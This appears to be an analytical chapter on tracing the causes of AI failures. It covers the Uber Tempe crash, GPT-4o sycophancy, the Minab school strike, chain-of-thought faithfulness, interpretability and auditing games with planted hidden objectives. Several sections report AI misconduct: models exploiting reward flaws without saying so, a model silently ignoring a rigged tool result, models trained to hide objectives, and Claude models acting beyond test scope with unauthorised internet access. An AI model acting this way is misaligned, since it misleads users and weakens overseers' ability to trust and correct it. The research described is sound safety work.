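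Long agent logs are difficult for a different reason, because an early mistake may do no visible damage until many steps later. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can find such mistakes. Its benchmark, Who&When, uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test applied to a log, and it has the same weakness when two separate errors would each have ruined the task. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. Those results come from models available in early 2025, and current models probably do much better.

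### Reporting what the evidence supports

The firm in the invented case files an incident report that rates confidence in each claim separately: high for the poisoned training data, medium for the path through the firm's own system, and low for the behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed. This is better than one overall verdict, since a court can rely on the strong claims without accepting the weak ones. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their procedure on a body of real investigations, and that the field has no agreed standard of evidence. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard reporting template either, and proposed one. They also note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which other high-risk industries study routinely.

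### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. Uber supplied the car's recorded data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The following sequence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

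| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; the system plans to steer round her |
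| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The human operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label, so it treated the woman as a new object each time it relabelled her. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not merely to soften one.

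Volvo and Uber then ran simulations to test whether a different system would have prevented the crash. Uber's setup switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that, with its braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Both results are plausible, but each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

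The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

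The inquiry explained three of the four levels of "why": the sequence of events, the parts that failed and the management decisions. It did not explain the fourth, which is what in the perception software's computation led it to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The engineers could make important repairs without that answer because the discarded positions and the braking delay came from design rules that they could read and change. A car in which one large neural network handles everything from the camera image to the brakes would have fewer such rules.

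### OpenAI's inquiry into its own model

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

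OpenAI gave a tentative explanation. During training, a model receives reward signals for good responses, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy, and the trial users liked the update. OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

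Self-investigation is valuable because a regulator with only black-box access could not have learned from the model's outputs that OpenAI had overruled its testers. But OpenAI described the cause as an "early assessment" and reported no experiment to confirm it, such as retraining the model without the ratings signal and checking whether the flattery disappeared. Although OpenAI had full access to the weights, it explained the failure in terms of training and management and did not describe the computation that produced a flattering answer. Outsiders also had little chance to check, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, expecting its effects to be subtle, and was changing the system again within three days of the full release.

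### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. Maven combined satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield and generated plans of attack, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

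The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The public's information therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials, who disagree about what was at fault.

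Nearly all accounts of the Minab school strike involve outdated information. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated it since 2015. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried reports that a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the warning never reached the commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging version from CNN, whose sources said the targeting platform repeatedly alerted officials to recheck old intelligence and that they ignored the alerts for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since officers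 may have seen a general alert about old data without seeing the analyst's note. But they describe different kinds of failure, a design fault in the unlinked databases and a decision by particular people to override alerts.

The role of AI is the most disputed point. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Erfan's partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises the same Bloomberg investigation. Its headline goes further than its text, which lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts alongside over-reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September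 2026).

Humans and AI can both contribute to a failure. If Maven recommended the school because its database was wrong, and nobody checked because the system had made targeting so fast, then the database, the software and the missing check could all be but-for causes. Investigators need the records to establish whether that happened. The model's developer may lack logs of its use, even if it has all the model's weights. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

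US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has acted on some view of the cause. It tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Without the findings, outsiders cannot judge whether more AI checking addresses the fault or adds to the over-reliance that some officials blamed. The families of the dead have no official explanation of why the school was on the target list, though the Pentagon may well know.

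## How far the cause can be traced inside a neural network

Neither the Tempe inquiry nor OpenAI's account of GPT-4o explained what in the model's computation led to the failure. Researchers have methods for investigating this, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that these methods usually explain a model's behaviour in general rather than reconstruct one past incident from evidence a court would accept.

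### Scoring the inputs

Input attribution gives each pixel, word or data field in an input a score for its contribution to the output. The investigator supplies the model, the input and a baseline, which is a neutral input such as an all-black image.

Suppose the driverless car's model computes a "pedestrian score" from two regions of the image, the legs and the head. The score is 0 when both regions are black, 2 when only the legs are visible, 1 when only the head is visible, and 5 when both are. SHAP, a widely used method, averages what each region adds to the score over every possible order of revealing them. The legs add 2 if revealed first and 4 if revealed second, so their attribution is 3. The head adds 1 if revealed first and 3 if revealed second, so its attribution is 2. The two attributions sum to 5, the full difference from the baseline score of 0.

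Researchers call a method complete if its attributions always add up in this way. They call it linear if each input gets the attribution it would get alone whenever a model sums separate effects of its inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, are both complete and linear. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022) proved that someone who sees only the output of a complete and linear method cannot, in general, do better than random guessing about how the model would respond to a change in an input. The proof's two main conditions are that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the investigator is asking about, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave in many different ways outside that range. Both usually hold for ordinary neural networks.

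The method compares the image with a distant baseline, while the investigator wants to know what a modest change would have done. For example, suppose a model's only input is the brightness x of a region, its pedestrian score is x(3 − x), and the baseline is black (x = 0). At brightness 2 the score is 2, so the region gets an attribution of +2. Brightening the region to 3 would lower the score to 0, although the positive attribution seems to mean that more light would help. At brightness 3 the attribution is also 0, even though dimming the region to 2 would raise the score again.

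The theorem covers the worst case across a class of models, so it does not show that any particular attribution is wrong, but an investigator needs other evidence before relying on one. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, and they recommend the simpler method of querying the model many times with altered inputs. An investigator could shorten the pedestrian's coat in the image, or brighten the dusk, and see which change restores the right label. This applies the but-for test to the input and needs only black-box access to the right version of the model. It identifies the part of the input that mattered but not how the network used it.

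*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution fails even on very simple functions of one group of correlated inputs, but it also proves a positive result for methods that score whole groups. Scoring regions is therefore the safer choice for images, where neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is the easiest evidence for an investigator to read. Its value depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the process that produced the answer.

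To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that Turpin and colleagues used superficial hints of this kind in 2023 and found that models rationalised the resulting answers without mentioning the hints.

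Models built to reason at length more often mention what influenced their answers, but they still usually leave it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

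How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An investigator therefore can't apply one benchmark's faithfulness rate to a different case. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supporting it with different arguments each time.

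These tests may exaggerate the problem for serious incidents, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the evaluator METR (2025) used clues that took several steps to exploit, the written reasoning nearly always showed the model exploiting them. This result is reassuring only as long as models need to write out hard steps, and that need is shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can still provide evidence of a model's misconduct, but if it doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor played no part.

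### Tracing the computation

Interpretability researchers look for the cause of a failure in the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it runs. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called attribution graphs. Researchers train a substitute network that imitates the original but computes with millions of "features", few of which are active at once. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest links as a graph. To test the graph, they suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

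Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed a "Texas" feature as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced this feature with the features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The method also showed that the model misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. The model wrote that it had carried the one, but the graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit.

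Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who reported these cases in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a fraction of the mechanism. That rate is workable for a researcher who can choose among prompts, but an accident investigator has to explain the specific output that caused the harm.

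The two best-known industry teams have since changed their approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors that use this translation, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

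The interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about individual neurons. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 2.9%. According to the post, nobody knows whether the techniques work on the leading labs' unpublished designs. An average like this also gives an investigator little assurance, because the rare output that hurt somebody may depend on some of the activations that the test removed.

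*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation method, a natural language autoencoder built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, produces an approximation of the activation, R(z), from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two, ‖h − R(z)‖². Reconstructions from the resulting texts accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

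That formula does not reward a text for being true. The verbalizer's texts often contain made-up details, such as a quotation that was never in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more accurate than specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the prompt. There are no comparable known answers for claims about the model's internal reasoning, so they treat the texts as hypotheses and test them by other means.

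In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translated activations suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92". The translations mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion is an interpretation, and in a court case about a more serious error the two sides would dispute it.

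Any of these methods can also find patterns that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparent brain responses to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that attribution, feature analysis and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An investigator should therefore run the same analysis on a random network. If the resulting explanation is equally convincing, the original one is weak evidence of the cause.

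### Tracing the training data

To repair a model for good, engineers often need to know which training examples taught it the bad behaviour. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If z is one of n training examples and q is the harmful output, removing z changes the model's loss on q by approximately

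(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists how the loss on z changes with each weight, and H is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. If a model has a single weight, gradients of 4 for q and 3 for z, a curvature of 2 and 100 training examples, the estimate is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 ÷ 100 = 0.06. Removing z would raise the loss on the harmful output by 0.06. For a language model, that makes the output about 6% less likely, so z promoted it slightly.

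The formula assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights and that removing an example moves them only a little. Large networks violate the first assumption, and H is too big to compute exactly. Grosse and colleagues (2023) used an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. But Bae and colleagues (2022) found that for neural networks the estimates often poorly match the effect of fully retraining the model without the example. They better match, roughly, the effect of adjusting the finished model without the example while keeping its behaviour close to what it is now. An investigator can use influence scores to decide where to look in the data, but the scores don't measure but-for causation.

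Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different method to trace a real fault to its source. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The translated activations showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began writing in it, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Retraining without them would be the conclusive test, but the correct prediction is already good evidence. The case also connects the third and fourth levels of "why", since the researchers found the mistake in preparing the data by studying the model's computation.

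### Blind tests with a planted fault

After a real incident, nobody can be certain that a convincing explanation is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault and asking investigators who do not know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often investigators succeed. These tests are therefore the most direct evidence on whether Principle 7 is feasible at the level of computation and training.

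Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

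In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors and a smaller Claude model as the target. Without access to the training data, agents with the translation tool found the root cause 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool helped, but a 15% success rate is still far below what a court or regulator would want. The researchers also applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature, an advantage a real investigator would lack. A version trained on a later layer did not reveal the objective.

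Searching the data still worked well, but having more data to search did not always help. Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the invented study, did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with full access expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there, the same mistake human investigators make when they settle early on a favourite theory.

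Later tests cover more kinds of fault. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), contains 56 models with 14 types of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. Its AI auditors did best with tools that question the model in varied ways from outside. Tools that had done well when tested alone often failed to help in a full investigation. The way the researchers had planted a behaviour also strongly affected how easily the auditors found it.

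That dependence on the method of planting is the main reason for caution. A planted fault has one cause, and the auditors know there is something to find. The training data in the Oxford study also contained distinctive text. A natural fault may come from several changes that were harmless on their own, which is how OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery. But models are rarely trained to hide natural faults, so some will be easier to find than the planted ones, as the language-switching case was.

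Anthropic investigated several natural failures in 2026. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

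Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Engineers can confirm the first, a management cause, by inspecting the configuration. The other two are patterns of behaviour, and there is no known correct answer against which to check an explanation of what produced them.

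### Whether an opaque model is acceptable

The inside of a neural network is often hard to explain, so one response is to avoid such networks where mistakes are grave. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She proposed using models that people can read instead. For predicting rearrest, a few rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

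The impossibility theorem and the dead-salmon results both support Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards. Her proposal is most convincing for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as loans, parole and perhaps the insulin pump's dose. A manufacturer that picks an opaque model for these decisions should have to show that it performs better. No readable set of rules comes close to a large network at recognising pedestrians or conversing, so for those uses her advice leaves a choice between doing without the system and accepting some opacity.

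The ethicist Alex John London would accept a system that no one can explain if its accuracy had been carefully tested for a defined use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he observed that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that plausible theories of mechanism have often misled medicine. He thinks that demanding an explanation can deprive patients of a more reliable tool. The false explanations that Méloux and colleagues describe strengthen this argument, because a wrong account of a mechanism could lead engineers to repair the wrong thing.

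But Principle 7 is about why a system caused harm, and reliability doesn't establish that. A trial can show that a pump harms one user in ten thousand without telling the injured user why it harmed her. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to measure, which is how GPT-4o's flattery got through. London's standard is a good one for deciding whether to release a system, but an inquiry is also needed after a harm.

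The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that such an inquiry can fully succeed with advanced systems. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), he argued that an accurate explanation of a sufficiently complex system would be too complex for people to understand, and that an understandable one would leave something out and so be inaccurate. The difficulties that led Anthropic and DeepMind to give up on complete accounts fit this prediction. But his argument rules out only a complete account, which Principle 7 does not ask for and an investigator seldom needs. The explanation "The training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers" leaves out nearly everything about Claude Opus 4.6, but it is short, checkable and enough to repair the fault.

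The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued against the idea that machines are inscrutable in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He reasoned that people design software for a purpose, choose its data and decide that it is fit for use, so others can always examine those choices along with the system's inputs, outputs and effects. In his view, talk of mysterious algorithms distracts from the question of who had the power to make those choices. The sociologist Alondra Nelson goes further and describes what she calls "algorithmic agnotology", where agnotology means the strategic production of ignorance. According to the abstract of Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, AI companies are selectively transparent and present their systems' limitations as "mysterious rather than systemic". Society + Technology at UW (2025) reported that in the lecture she compared these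 companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spread doubt about their products' harms.

Most of the evidence supports Kroll on three of the four levels of "why". Nobody had to look inside a network to discover Uber's braking delay or the misconfigured security tests, and a company that answered questions about them with "neural networks are black boxes" would be making an excuse. On the third level, the results of the blind tests are more mixed. The human teams with both the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but AI agents that could inspect the model's activations but not its training data usually failed. Some of the ignorance about causes is therefore genuine, though a company that withholds its training data adds to it.

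Nelson's charge of strategy also requires evidence of intent in each case. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident. The oversight looks like an honest mistake, but Anthropic discovered it because it was assembling transcripts to share with an outside organization, METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts.
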